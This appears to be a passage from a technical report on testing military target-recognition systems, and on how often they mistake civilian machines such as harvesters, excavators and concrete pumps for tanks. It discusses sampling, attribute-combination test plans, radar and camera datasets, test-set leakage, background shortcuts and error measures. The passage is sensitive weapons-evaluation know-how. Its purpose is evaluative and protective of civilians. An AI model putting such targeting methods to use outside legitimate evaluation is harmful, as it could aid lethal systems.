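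The frame also needs weights for how likely the weapon is to encounter each object, which depends on how much time the object spends in the open. Suppose a district has 9,000 cars, 900 tractors and 100 harvesters. On a July afternoon, perhaps 900 of the cars, 450 of the tractors and 80 of the harvesters are outside the villages, where the weapon would search. Harvesters are 1% of the district's machines but nearly 6% of those the weapon could encounter. In January, the harvesters are all in barns. War also changes the mix, as people flee in overloaded farm trailers and aid convoys arrive, so a frame built from peacetime records may be out of date.

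Finally, the evaluator has to obtain every object drawn. Replacing a home-made tractor with a factory-built one changes the sample, probably in the recogniser's favour. If the evaluator can't obtain the home-made tractor, it is better to report it as missing, so that readers can work out how much the result would change if the recogniser had labelled every missing object hostile.

### Choosing objects by their attributes

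For a failure search, the evaluator wants objects that resemble targets in the sensor's data. In *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery*, See, Schneider and Kuperman (1998) asked ten people to look for a mobile missile launcher in 1,560 simulated radar images. Some of the images also contained military cargo trucks, intended as confusers. The trucks had no effect on how often the operators found the launcher or raised a false alarm. See and colleagues suggested that the truck's radar return was too different from the launcher's to be confusing. If they had been testing software, using these trucks as confusers could have made it look safer than it was.

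Evaluators can choose objects more systematically by describing them in terms of attributes that a sensor responds to. Suppose an evaluator picks five: length, what the object stands on, any long protruding part, any raised body on top, and where it is hottest. These attributes affect whether a system could mistake an object for a tank, which has tracks, a long gun and a rotating turret. If each attribute has four possible values, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations, which is far too many to test. However, 16 well-chosen objects are enough to include every pair of values from different attributes, such as "tracks" with "under 6 metres".

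Any two attributes have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so the test needs at least 16 objects. The five attributes form ten pairs of attributes, which makes 160 pairs of values. Each object has ten of these, so 16 objects can include all 160 only if no pair of values appears twice. The plan below does this. In the "raised body" column, "in line" means a rotating body that points along the object, and "turned" means one that points to the side.

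| | Length | Stands on | Long part | Raised body | Hottest part | Object that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10–13 m | 2–3 axles | Sideways | Fixed | One end | Combine harvester, unloading pipe out |
| 2 | 10–13 m | 4+ axles | Upright | None | Several | Truck with drilling rig, mast up |
| 3 | 10–13 m | Ground | Over one end | Turned | Middle | None on sale |
| 4 | 10–13 m | Tracks | None | In line | None | None on sale |
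| 5 | Under 6 m | 2–3 axles | Upright | In line | Middle | Boom lift, platform raised |
| 6 | Under 6 m | 4+ axles | Sideways | Turned | None | None on sale |
| 7 | Under 6 m | Ground | None | None | One end | Improvised shelter with a stove |
| 8 | Under 6 m | Tracks | Over one end | Fixed | Several | Small tracked loader with a lifting jib |
| 9 | 6–10 m | 2–3 axles | Over one end | None | None | Parked flatbed truck, pipes overhanging |
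| 10 | 6–10 m | 4+ axles | None | Fixed | Middle | Tipper truck carrying hot asphalt |
| 11 | 6–10 m | Ground | Sideways | In line | Several | None on sale |
| 12 | 6–10 m | Tracks | Upright | Turned | One end | Excavator, arm raised |
| 13 | Over 13 m | 2–3 axles | None | Turned | Several | None on sale |
| 14 | Over 13 m | 4+ axles | Over one end | In line | One end | Concrete pump, boom folded |
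| 15 | Over 13 m | Ground | Upright | Fixed | None | Unheated workshop with a chimney |
| 16 | Over 13 m | Tracks | Sideways | None | Middle | Large trenching machine, side conveyor |

The evaluator can hire nine of these objects, including the harvester, the drilling truck and the concrete pump, and can visit the workshop on site. The evaluator has to specify the state of the hired objects as well as their type, because a drilling truck with its mast down and its drill engine off would belong in a different row of the table.

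The other six have to be built. Nobody sells improvised shelters, so the evaluator would put one up from the tarpaulins, poles and sheet metal that people in the region use. Rows 3, 4, 6, 11 and 13 match no common product. An excavator without its arm, lengthened with steel panels, might do for row 4. An evaluator who is confident that nothing in the region has a given pair of values can reasonably drop such a row. But objects that match no product may still exist there. Somebody may have bolted a crane to a shipping container, which is roughly what row 3 describes, and the sampling frame is most likely to have missed home-made objects like that.

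An evaluator who instead started from one ordinary object and changed one attribute at a time would also need 16 objects, the original and 15 variations, but these would include only 70 of the 160 pairs. Higdon (2001), in *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, criticised one-at-a-time testing of recognisers because it can't show what happens when two conditions combine. Higdon recommended changing several conditions together, and using a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations when the full set is too large. The thesis dealt with conditions such as camouflage and used simulated results, but the same reasoning applies to the attributes of objects.

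Covering every pair still leaves out most larger combinations. The plan contains 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three attribute values. It lacks, for example, the combination of tracks, a rotating body in line with them, and a long part over one end, which describes both a tank and an excavator driving with its arm stretched out in front. That excavator is perhaps the first object that anyone should test. Covering all combinations of three would take 64 objects. Testers could use fewer by starting with the 16 and adding the combinations closest to the targets on the training list.

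If the recogniser labels the excavator in row 12 hostile, the evaluator can look for the attribute responsible by lowering the arm, turning the body or letting the engine cool, one change at a time, and checking when the label changes. The cause may also be something that isn't on the list, because a neural network learns its own features and a human list of attributes is only a guess at them.

The share of hostile labels among the 16 combinations also doesn't estimate how often the system would label civilian objects hostile in the region, because the plan gives a combination that turns up once in 10,000 encounters the same weight as one that turns up daily.

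### AdaptSAPS, a test set from 2003

The US Air Force published a radar test set with civilian-looking confusers in August 2003. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross presented it in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)* as a tool for research on recognisers that keep learning after deployment. The recogniser is first trained on only 72 images of a single T-72 tank and 72 of easy background. It then goes through a series of "missions", each with 120 small images in random order. For each image, it gives a probability that a target is present, and the test software then supplies the correct answer so that the recogniser can adapt.

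| Mission | Targets | Clutter set | Confusers | Target / confuser / clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Benign | Standard T-72 | A | None | 40 / 0 / 60% |
| 2. Baseline | T-72, varied conditions | B | Slicy | 40 / 10 / 50% |
| 3. Target-rich | T-72, varied conditions | B | Slicy | 60 / 10 / 30% |
| 4. Target-poor | T-72, varied conditions | B | Slicy | 30 / 10 / 60% |
| 5. Hard clutter | T-72, varied conditions | D | Slicy | 40 / 10 / 50% |
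| 6. Confusers | T-72, varied conditions | B | Slicy, truck, bulldozer | 40 / 30 / 30% |
| 7. Tracked targets | Tracked types | B | Slicy | 40 / 10 / 50% |
| 8. Wheeled targets | Combat types | B | Slicy | 40 / 10 / 50% |
| 9. Moderate | Tracked types | C | Slicy, truck | 40 / 20 / 40% |
| 10. Hard | Combat types | D | Slicy, truck, bulldozer | 40 / 30 / 30% |

Radar engineers use "Slicy", an object built from simple geometric shapes, to study reflections. It is the only confuser in six of the ten missions. The D7 bulldozer, a civilian type, appears in two missions. The ZIL-131 truck appears in three, but it was designed for the Soviet army, so this small collection of confusers is only partly civilian.

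The images come from the public MSTAR data, which include 573 images of the bulldozer and 573 of the truck. Each set shows one physical vehicle from many directions, at two slightly different downward angles. A recogniser that rejected all 573 bulldozer images would have shown that it can reject that bulldozer, but this would be almost no evidence that it can reject other bulldozers, let alone excavators. The adaptive format makes this worse, because after the recogniser has seen the first bulldozer image and received the answer, every later bulldozer image shows a vehicle that is no longer unfamiliar.

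The clutter is more interesting. The Air Force team ran a prescreener, the early stage that picks out spots worth a closer look, over 100 large radar images of countryside near Huntsville, Alabama. It produced what Wise and colleagues give as 1,160 "target-like" images, although their counts for the six categories add up to 1,159:

| Category | Examples | Images | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated man-made objects | Small buildings, vehicles | 345 | D |
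| Isolated natural objects | Trees, rocks | 310 | C |
| Man-made edges and corners | Fences, roads | 189 | B |
| Man-made uniform areas | Large buildings, parking lots | 122 | B |
| Natural uniform areas | Grass, forest canopy | 120 | A |
| Natural edges and corners | Tree lines, streams | 73 | B |

The prescreener picked out these objects in one real landscape, and nobody chose them for their appearance, so they are closer to a sample for estimating a rate than the bulldozer and the truck are. Set D probably contains many civilian vehicles and sheds, but the labels give only the category. An evaluator who found that a recogniser called 20 of the 345 objects targets therefore couldn't say what kinds of object they were. The official score would also obscure these errors, because it combines results for confusers and clutter into one measure of how well the recogniser separates targets from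 everything else.

Other researchers have used the same few machines in different roles. According to *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016), perhaps the earliest study of confuser rejection in radar images used the D7 bulldozer and the 2S1, a self-propelled howitzer. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) describes the usual ten-class version of MSTAR, in which the bulldozer and the truck are both training classes. A recogniser trained on that version needs to be tested on objects outside those ten classes.

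Researchers may also assign the roles by convenience. Flynn and colleagues used class numbers to divide their radar classes into targets, negative classes and unfamiliar objects. They wanted more targets than confusers, which suited their purpose of comparing training methods. But a split like this doesn't represent the objects a weapon would meet or those most likely to fool it.

### Civilian objects in other datasets

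More recent datasets contain many more images, but most have few kinds of civilian object.

| Dataset | Sensor | Civilian content |
|---|---|---|
| DSIAC (2006) | Visible and thermal cameras | A pickup and a sport utility vehicle |
| ATRNet-STAR (2025) | Radar | 40 vehicle types |
| MilCivVeh (2025) | Visible-light cameras | Cars |
| STORE (2026) | Cameras on drones and on the ground | Cars and vans |

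The DSIAC database, named after the US defence information centre that distributes it, contains visible and thermal images that the US Army made for developers of recognisers. *FDCT* (2025) counts 340,200 visible frames and 174,600 thermal ones. They show ten vehicles and guns, of which *Contrastive Learning and Cycle Consistency-based Transductive Transfer Learning for Target Annotation* (2024) lists two as civilian, the pickup and the sport utility vehicle. Testers can use the frames to measure how distance, angle and temperature affect the labels for those two vehicles, but they need other images to test farm and construction machinery, which the database doesn't include.

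*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) has by far the widest range of civilian types. The team, at China's National University of Defense Technology, started from Chinese and European standards for classifying vehicles. They divided vehicles by purpose into cars, buses, trucks and special vehicles, then by size and structure into 21 subclasses, and collected as many models as they could. Radar on a drone recorded the vehicles at four downward angles in a city, a factory, woodland, sand and bare soil. The work took nearly two years, with eight people collecting data for six months and 14 labelling it for about four months. As Shaya points out, the reported total of 194,324 images counts each image twice, so there are about 97,000 distinct images.

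Liu and colleagues published the length, width and height of every vehicle, so an evaluator could check which attributes the collection covers. By Shaya's count, the 40 types are 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special vehicles. This mix reflects the vehicle standards they began with, and such standards have no category for home-made machines. The special vehicles and the trucks with unusual structures are the most likely to be mistaken for military equipment. The dataset has only 11 of the 40 types in woodland and on bare soil.

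ATRNet-STAR also contains no military vehicles, so an evaluator has to get the targets from somewhere else. Liu and colleagues offer one benchmark that combines their 40 vehicle types with the ten from MSTAR. All 50 are in the training set, so every civilian type is a known class. An evaluator could hold out some civilian types, but a recogniser might then distinguish the American MSTAR images from the Chinese ATRNet-STAR images by the radar or the background rather than by the vehicle.

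Of the newer camera datasets, MilCivVeh has the most worrying design for this purpose. Researchers built it to study attacks on training data, and *AutoDetect* (2025) reports that it has 1,456 images in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. Because it has no civilian trucks, it can't be used to train a recogniser to tell an army truck from a farm truck, or to test whether it can.

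STORE is a European defence project that filmed vehicles at a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,316 frames from 80 of its videos, with snow, rain and trees partly hiding some of the objects. The vehicles include tanks, howitzers and several armoured carriers, but the only civilian ones are cars and vans. Liezenga and colleagues merged them all into one class called "vehicle" because the models they tested had learned from civilian images and had no military labels, so a model could get a perfect score without distinguishing a van from a tank.

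Large collections of everyday photographs contain more variety. Liezenga and colleagues list cranes, fire engines, carriages and "machinery vehicles" among the 365 classes in Objects365, a general dataset for training object detectors. Such collections can suggest objects to test, and might supply test images for a recogniser that uses an ordinary camera at ground level. They are little help with radar or thermal images, which somebody has to collect by taking the sensor to the object.

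### Keeping the test objects hidden

Developers who know which objects are in the test can add them to the training data as negatives, and the evaluator then needs new unfamiliar objects. Adding them isn't necessarily dishonest, because a developer who learns that the software failed on concrete pumps would be negligent not to fix the problem.

A test set can also lose its value if developers use its results to choose between versions of the software, even if none of its objects enter the training data. Suppose a recogniser would give a hostile label to 20% of unfamiliar civilian object types, and the test has 20 types. A single version will make four errors on average. If the developer submits 30 equally good versions whose errors are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will make no more than one error. If the developer picks that version, its measured error rate will be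 5% or less, while its true rate is still 20%. Real versions share many of their errors, so the effect would usually be smaller, but each further submission adds to it. Using the test results to set a rejection threshold biases the measured rate in the same way.

Wise and colleagues mention a list of 150 papers that had already used MSTAR's public images, and they warn users that the data in AdaptSAPS are "completely unsequestered", meaning that nobody has held any of them back from developers. More than 20 years later, Liu and colleagues estimate that over half of all studies of radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR, with accuracy near 99% on its standard test. Some of that accuracy comes from real progress, but some must come from researchers spending two decades keeping whatever methods worked on the same vehicles.

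*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of methods tested on MSTAR, proposed a fixed benchmark whose test images would have secret labels. This would stop developers from scoring their own attempts as often as they like. Secret labels wouldn't be enough for a test on unfamiliar objects, because a developer who can see a picture of a bulldozer doesn't need the label. The evaluator also has to keep secret which objects are in the test and where it recorded them.

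Keeping the test set hidden from the developer takes an evaluator who doesn't work for the developer. Ross and Mossing (1999), in *MSTAR evaluation methodology*, listed the importance of independence among the lessons of three years of regular evaluations. Only the partners in the STORE project can use its images, which guarantees that no publicly available model has been trained on them. But the partners include companies that make military equipment, such as Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and Hensoldt, so a buyer couldn't treat the set as hidden from suppliers. The images are also already used for more than evaluation. Liezenga and colleagues used their frames only for evaluation, but Alblas and colleagues set aside 382 STORE images to calculate the class averages their method needed.

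An evaluator can keep a hidden set useful for longer by limiting the number of submissions and reporting only the overall rate. Developers need details to fix their software, but they can get those from a failure search on other objects, which they can repeat as often as they like. The evaluator can also divide the hidden objects into batches, use one batch for each formal test, and give it to developers as training material afterwards. The evaluator has to divide the objects by type, because a developer who has seen one concrete pump from the front probably knows how to adapt the software to the next one.

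## Is the object really unfamiliar, and is the recogniser reacting to it?

An evaluator can choose good test objects, keep them hidden from the developer and still misread the result. The recogniser may have learned about harvesters, for example, before the developer trained it on any military images. Or it may reject a harvester because of the field behind it. In both cases the hostile-label rate is accurate, but it doesn't show how the recogniser handles a new kind of object.

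### Where the harvester is missing from

Developers usually build a recogniser by taking a network already trained on a huge general collection of images (pretraining) and training it further on a much smaller military set (fine-tuning). The recogniser then chooses from a list of labels. "Absent from training" can therefore mean several things, and each results in a different test.

| Where harvesters are missing | What the recogniser has already had | What a test on harvesters measures |
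|---|---|---|
| Label list only | Harvesters in pretraining and fine-tuning, perhaps as negatives | Whether it learned to reject objects it was shown |
| Label list and fine-tuning | Harvesters among the general pretraining images | Whether general visual knowledge helps it reject objects outside its military training |
| Label list, fine-tuning and pretraining | Nothing closer than similar machines | How it handles a new type |

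A test of a camera-based recogniser on tractors or cranes usually belongs in the middle row. The STORE study shows how easy this is to miss. Its private recordings can't have been in any public model's training data, but the types of object in them could have been. Two of the eight families of detector that Liezenga and colleagues tested, YOLO-World and RT-DETR, had been trained on Objects365, whose classes include "Machinery Vehicle" and "Crane". If the STORE team had filmed a crane, the recording would have been new to YOLO-World even though it had already been trained on cranes. YOLO-World had also been trained on 3.3 million captioned images from the web, and nobody has a list of every object in those.

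The other six families were trained only on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that has no crane class. But unlabelled cranes may still appear in the background of its street scenes.

Tests with public images are weaker still, because the model may have been trained on the same images. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) used public pictures of 18 military vehicle types to test nine versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025), an open version of CLIP was about 14 percentage points more accurate on test images that had leaked into its pretraining data than on the others. Exposure may not explain the whole gap, since widely copied pictures may also be easier to recognise. New recordings remove this problem, but the recogniser may still have been trained on other images of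 the same type of object.

### Does earlier exposure change the result?

An evaluator can also wrongly believe that a type is absent from the training data. Balachandran tested a reject rule meant to separate memos, supposedly an unfamiliar class, from other scanned documents. The AUROC was 0.326, far worse than guessing. The network had trained on memos, and the rule's reference data included them, so the rule correctly treated memos as familiar. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911.

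If a test wrongly counts bulldozers as unfamiliar, the effect on a target recogniser's results depends on how the developer used them in training. The reject rule would look worse than it is if bulldozers were part of a broad known class such as "vehicle", and better than it is if they were negatives (examples the recogniser was trained to reject).

Balachandran proposed a check for the first of these mistakes. It relies on the fact that a classifier trained with the correct labels separates a leaked class almost perfectly, while ordinary reject rules do badly on it. In controlled experiments, the check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings. It needs the network's features, which a supplier may not want to share.

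Exposure in pretraining has less predictable effects. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) took networks pretrained on ImageNet in different ways and retrained only the last layer to recognise ten classes of small photographs. They then showed the networks new pictures of ImageNet classes outside those ten. The maximum softmax rule had an AUROC of 0.96 when the network was pretrained on labelled images, but 0.69 when it was pretrained with MoCo v2, a method that learns from images without labels. Yet the two networks were almost equally accurate on the ten known classes.

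Miyai and colleagues attribute the difference to where the unfamiliar images fall in feature space. Pretraining with labels pulls images of the same class together, so an unfamiliar class that was in the pretraining data tends to form its own cluster, away from the known classes. Pretraining without labels scatters these images more widely, and some of them land in regions that the last layer assigns to known classes. On low-resolution pictures unlike anything in ImageNet, the two networks differed much less, at 0.90 and 0.88. This comparison is less clean because a network may react to the low resolution without reacting to the new object.

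Other results conflict. *In or Out?* (2023) found that pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet greatly improved detection of unfamiliar classes, but no more for those in the larger version than for others. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) found that pretraining on larger collections worsened detection of the hardest unfamiliar classes but not of the easier ones. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that the choice of pretraining data mattered more among the most accurate ones. So an evaluator can't correct for exposure by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

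Exposure is also a matter of degree. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that CLIP's accuracy in recognising combinations of objects can be predicted from how often each object appeared in its pretraining data. Tractors and cranes are probably common in web photographs, while the home-built bhotbhoti is probably rare.

A tractor is still a reasonable test object, because the recogniser in the field will have had the same pretraining as the one in the test and will encounter tractors. But results for tractors may not hold for objects that were missing from the pretraining images. Suppose a recogniser gives a hostile label to none of 30 common civilian types but to four of ten home-made ones. The overall rate of 10% hides the difference between 0% for the common types and 40% for the home-made ones. An evaluator can avoid this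 by sorting the object types by likely exposure in pretraining before the test and reporting a rate for each group.

Evaluators can only roughly sort objects into familiar and unfamiliar, because developers often don't disclose their pretraining data. If a model accepts text labels, the evaluator can test whether the version from before fine-tuning names the object correctly. A correct name is good evidence that the training data included that type of object, but a wrong name is weaker evidence that the type is new, since the data may have included it under another name.

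### Recognisers that take labels in words

Vision-language models seem to avoid the whole problem. CLIP turns images and phrases into lists of numbers of the same length, and it is trained to make the two lists similar when the phrase describes the image. To classify a picture, the user supplies a list of names and the model picks the one whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. Adding "combine harvester" to a list of tanks and carriers takes seconds and needs no new images. Open-vocabulary detectors such as YOLO-World, which find objects in a scene from names the user supplies, work in much the same way.

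But the list is still finite, and the model still picks a name from it. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested what happens when the right name is missing. They gave six models 50,000 photographs twice, first with all 1,000 class names and then with the correct name removed, so that any answer in the second round was wrong. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct answers from the first round, about half of all accepted answers were wrong. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of accepted answers correct kept less than 12% of the correct ones.

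Those figures are probably worse than a military recogniser would get on harvesters. ImageNet has many closely related classes, such as breeds of dog, so removing one name from the list often leaves a close substitute. The share of errors also depends on the mix of photographs, and here half had no right answer on the list. Still, the models could often have named these objects if the user had listed them, so wide pretraining didn't prevent the errors.

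Miller and colleagues tried adding 2,500 random strings of letters to the list of class names, as decoys for objects that matched no real name. For ImageBind, the model that gained most among those they single out, this cut the errors from 50,000 to about 22,900 but lowered accuracy on known classes from 76.8% to 68.4%. They also tried adding many more real class names, but this made the models worse both at naming known objects and at rejecting unlisted ones, so entering a whole dictionary is unlikely to work. *QueryAdapter* (2025) is more selective. It generates captions for the objects in its training images and uses the most common names as negatives. Applied to pictures of a farming district, this should produce "tractor" and "van", but it would probably still miss a rare or home-made machine.

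In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025) used YOLO-World only to find vehicles, because it misnamed unfamiliar ones, including a tank and a tractor. They passed each cropped image to one of 13 models, which either named the vehicle freely or chose from a list that included "novel". On photographs of eight military classes at 1,000 metres, GPT-4o was right 69% of the time with the list, and 74% when it first described the vehicle and reasoned about the label. At 3,000 to 5,000 metres, accuracy with the describe-first method fell to 36%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

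The accuracy figures can't be turned into a hostile-label rate, even for the simulated desert scenes that mixed military and general vehicles. Free answers are a particular problem because the models often used different names from those in the dataset, so Ranasinghe and colleagues counted the most frequent answer for each true class as correct. Read literally, this rule would count "tank" as correct for tractors if the model labelled most tractors as tanks. In a test on civilian objects, the evaluator needs to fix the list of hostile answers in advance.

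Fine-tuning can also take away a model's ability to use new words. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on MSTAR radar images with labels for ten vehicles and a geometric test object called Slicy. The best version was 98% accurate, but a version trained on short descriptions nearly always repeated one of them when asked whether a vehicle was wheeled or tracked. If a supplier says users can simply type in civilian labels, the fine-tuned version should therefore be tested, not the original. For radar, the original may be little use anyway. In early tests by Shaya, features from CLIP and a radar equivalent, used without fine-tuning, did far worse on MSTAR than fine-tuned networks.

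### When the background gives the answer

Ranasinghe and colleagues also showed their models simulated scenes in heavy rain. GPT-4o labelled one tank a boat, and its explanation included the phrase "the surrounding water". A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its answer, but the surroundings can contain enough information to determine the label.

Shaya measured how much information the pixels around the vehicle carry in radar images. He set every pixel in a square over the vehicle to zero, then trained and tested a network on what was left. On MSTAR, a square of 96 by 96 pixels in an image of 128 by 128 left a frame only 16 pixels wide. Another network got only the pixels inside the square. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

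| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

A network could still name the vehicle in nearly three quarters of MSTAR images after a blank square replaced it. Shaya notes that researchers have known about this weakness of MSTAR since 2004. The newer finding is that ATRNet-STAR has it too, although its recordings come from several scenes. The square was the same size for every vehicle, so the network couldn't infer the vehicle's length from it. The square's position helped very little, since a network that was given only which pixels were blank reached 5.2% accuracy.

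Shaya trained a separate network on the background alone, so these figures show that the background contains enough information to identify the vehicle, but not that an ordinary recogniser uses it. The evidence that recognisers use it comes from the new scenes. Networks trained on scenes of sandstone and bare soil did better in a factory, a city and woodland when given only the vehicle than when given the full image. This is hard to explain unless they had come to rely on the background.

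The 63.3% may also be inflated. ATRNet-STAR's official split for familiar scenes assigns images to the training and test sets at random, so the same vehicle on the same patch of ground, seen from almost the same direction, can appear in both sets. Shaya warns against random splits for this reason but kept the official one to make the results comparable.

More pretraining on radar images didn't help. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 of them, scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR from backgrounds alone, higher than Shaya's main network. The two networks were about equally accurate on full images, so the usual benchmark wouldn't reveal the difference.

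A recogniser can pick up cues from how the images were processed as well as from the ground. In the radar experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, most of the errors involved the tracked BMP-2 and the wheeled BTR-70. Both came from a different site than most of the other vehicles, and they were the only two whose images the team had converted with a particular program. Ramirez and colleagues suspect that the model learned one of these differences. A third vehicle from that site, the BTR-60, wasn't a main source of errors, which hints that the conversion program was the cue.

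Surroundings can be legitimate evidence, as when a human analyst sees a large machine in a half-cut wheat field and thinks of a harvester, but the cues in these experiments didn't carry over to new places. Shaya's background-only network was 75.6% accurate on other images from the scenes it had trained on, and 6.9% on new scenes. It had learned which vehicle stood on which patch of ground, knowledge that is useless to an army fighting somewhere else.

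### What this does to an open-set test

Suppose an evaluator films tanks at an army range and harvesters on a farm 50 kilometres away. The recogniser labels 95% of the tank images "tank" but only 5% of the harvester images. This looks like excellent rejection. Now suppose the evaluator also drives a tank to the farm and a harvester to the range, and gets these results:

| Share labelled "tank" | Army range | Farm |
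|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 95% | 12% |
| Harvesters | 88% | 5% |

Moving either vehicle from the range to the farm lowers the share by 83 percentage points, while swapping a tank for a harvester at the same site lowers it by only 7. The recogniser has mostly learned to tell the range from the farm. The first test could not show this because it included only tanks on the range and harvesters on the farm. On a battlefield that resembled the range, the recogniser would label most harvesters as tanks.

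Combining existing datasets, such as MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR, creates the same problem. It can also arise within one project. In the STORE frames that Liezenga and colleagues used, all the aerial views came from France and all the ground views came from Norway. Their best detector had an average precision (a score out of 100 that falls with missed and false detections) of 18.7 from the air and 29.7 from the ground. The viewpoint probably explains much of the gap, since objects look smaller from the air, but the data can't separate its effect from that of the site or the weather.

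The viewing angle can also make a recogniser more likely to give an unfamiliar object a known label. Shaya trained networks on radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. Thirty types had training images from two downward angles, and the other ten had them only from the first. Shaya then tested the ten at the second angle and compared the result with networks trained without any images from that angle.

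| Gap between the angles | Accuracy when no type had images at the test angle | Accuracy when only these ten lacked them | Share of the ten types' images assigned to the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

At the largest gap, the networks did much worse on the ten types because they had seen the other 30 at the test angle. They assigned 89.5% of the ten types' images to the other 30, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. According to Shaya, the networks had learned to associate the look of the test angle with the types they had seen at that angle.

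The networks had trained on the ten types from another direction, so these weren't unfamiliar objects, but the same mechanism could affect an open-set test. If a recogniser's training set has steep views only of hostile vehicles, a steep view may become a sign of a hostile vehicle, and a harvester seen from that angle would be more likely to get a hostile label. Differences between the recordings can therefore raise the measured rate as well as lower it.

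Reject rules can also respond to recording conditions. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of one network on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types, with heavy random noise added. The copies differed only in their random starting values. For four of them, the researchers flagged outliers using a nearest-neighbour rule, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of images like those in training.

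| Test images | Share flagged, lowest to highest of the four copies |
|---|---|
| Simulated vehicles, with noise | 1.3–1.6% |
| Simulated vehicles, without noise | 48–92% |
| Real vehicles, similar angles | 16–32% |
| Real vehicles, steeper angle | 82–96% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% |

Every vehicle in the table belongs to a known class. Removing the noise made the rule flag about half the images with one copy of the recogniser and nine tenths with another, even though the copies named 91% to 99% of those vehicles correctly. An evaluator who tested harvesters without noise and saw 90% of them flagged would naturally have concluded that the rule detects harvesters. The evaluator would have needed to include known vehicles in the same test to see that the rule was reacting to the missing noise.

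The rule had some use, since among the real images at similar angles, the networks were right more often on those it passed (76% to 92%) than on those it flagged (52% to 78%). Rainey and colleagues chose the four copies to cover a range of accuracy, so the share flagged may vary more between them than it would between four copies picked at random. Even so, the share of real vehicles flagged doubled from one copy to another with no change in the data or the design.

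### Controls

The most useful control is to record targets and civilian objects at the same sites, on the same patches of ground, at the same distances and angles, and in similar weather. A harvester recorded from far away may avoid a hostile label only because the recogniser can't make out its shape. Every image should use the same sensor settings and conversion software. Using one site removes differences between sites but gives little evidence about other places, so the evaluator needs several sites, including some the developer has never used.

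Real tanks are expensive to move, and an evaluator may have to work with recordings that already exist. Some further checks can show how far to trust them:

| Check | How to do it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | Record each spot with nothing on it, or blank out the object | The recogniser gives hostile labels to empty ground where tanks had stood |
| Object only | Blank out everything around the object | The label changes when the surroundings disappear |
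| Separability of backgrounds | Train a small classifier to tell target images from civilian ones by background alone | It does clearly better than chance on spots it hasn't seen |
| Known vehicles in the same conditions | Put targets or known civilian vehicles where the unfamiliar objects stood | The recogniser rejects them about as often as the unfamiliar objects |
| Repeated training | Train the recogniser several times from different random starts | The hostile-label rate varies widely |

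When an evaluator receives a finished recogniser, blanking has a drawback because the recogniser may react to the black square, which is itself unlike anything in training. Shaya dealt with this by training the networks on blanked images too, which requires two extra training runs per experiment and the developer's cooperation. A picture of the empty site avoids the problem because the evaluator doesn't have to alter it.

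Near-duplicates need their own rule. In *SAR-RAG*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) randomly split 14,108 MSTAR images into training and test halves and reported 99.2% accuracy. MSTAR shows each vehicle from many closely spaced directions, so many test images probably had near-duplicates in the training half. Video has the same problem because many frames come from the same recording. The 3,316 STORE frames come from only 80 videos, or about 41 frames each.

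Near-duplicates distort an open-set test most when the developer has used some civilian images as negatives or to set the threshold. Dividing the civilian images by object type, as with the hidden batches, prevents this. Known classes have to appear in both the developer's images and the test images, so for these the evaluator can use different physical vehicles, or at least different recordings.

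Repeated training is the check suppliers are most likely to skip, because they normally deliver only one version. If the rate varies a lot between training runs, the test result applies only to the version tested. A supplier who later retrains the recogniser, even on the same data, would need to have it tested again.

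## Which measures show how often civilian objects get a hostile label?

Papers on open-set recognition describe many measures for summarizing the thousands of labels a test produces, but most of them don't distinguish a harvester labelled "tank" from one labelled "car". A hypothetical test shows what each measure leaves out.

The evaluator tests a recogniser on 1,000 images of targets (tanks, armoured carriers and mobile missile launchers) and 1,000 images of unfamiliar civilian objects, 50 for each of 20 types. Its labels also include two civilian classes, "car" and "bus". The recogniser rejects any image whose highest raw score is below 6.

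| Images | Hostile label | "Car" or "bus" | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets | 900 (850 of them correct) | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 unfamiliar civilian objects | 60 | 100 | 840 |

The recogniser gives 160 civilian images a known label, so its acceptance rate is 16%. Its hostile-label rate is 6%.

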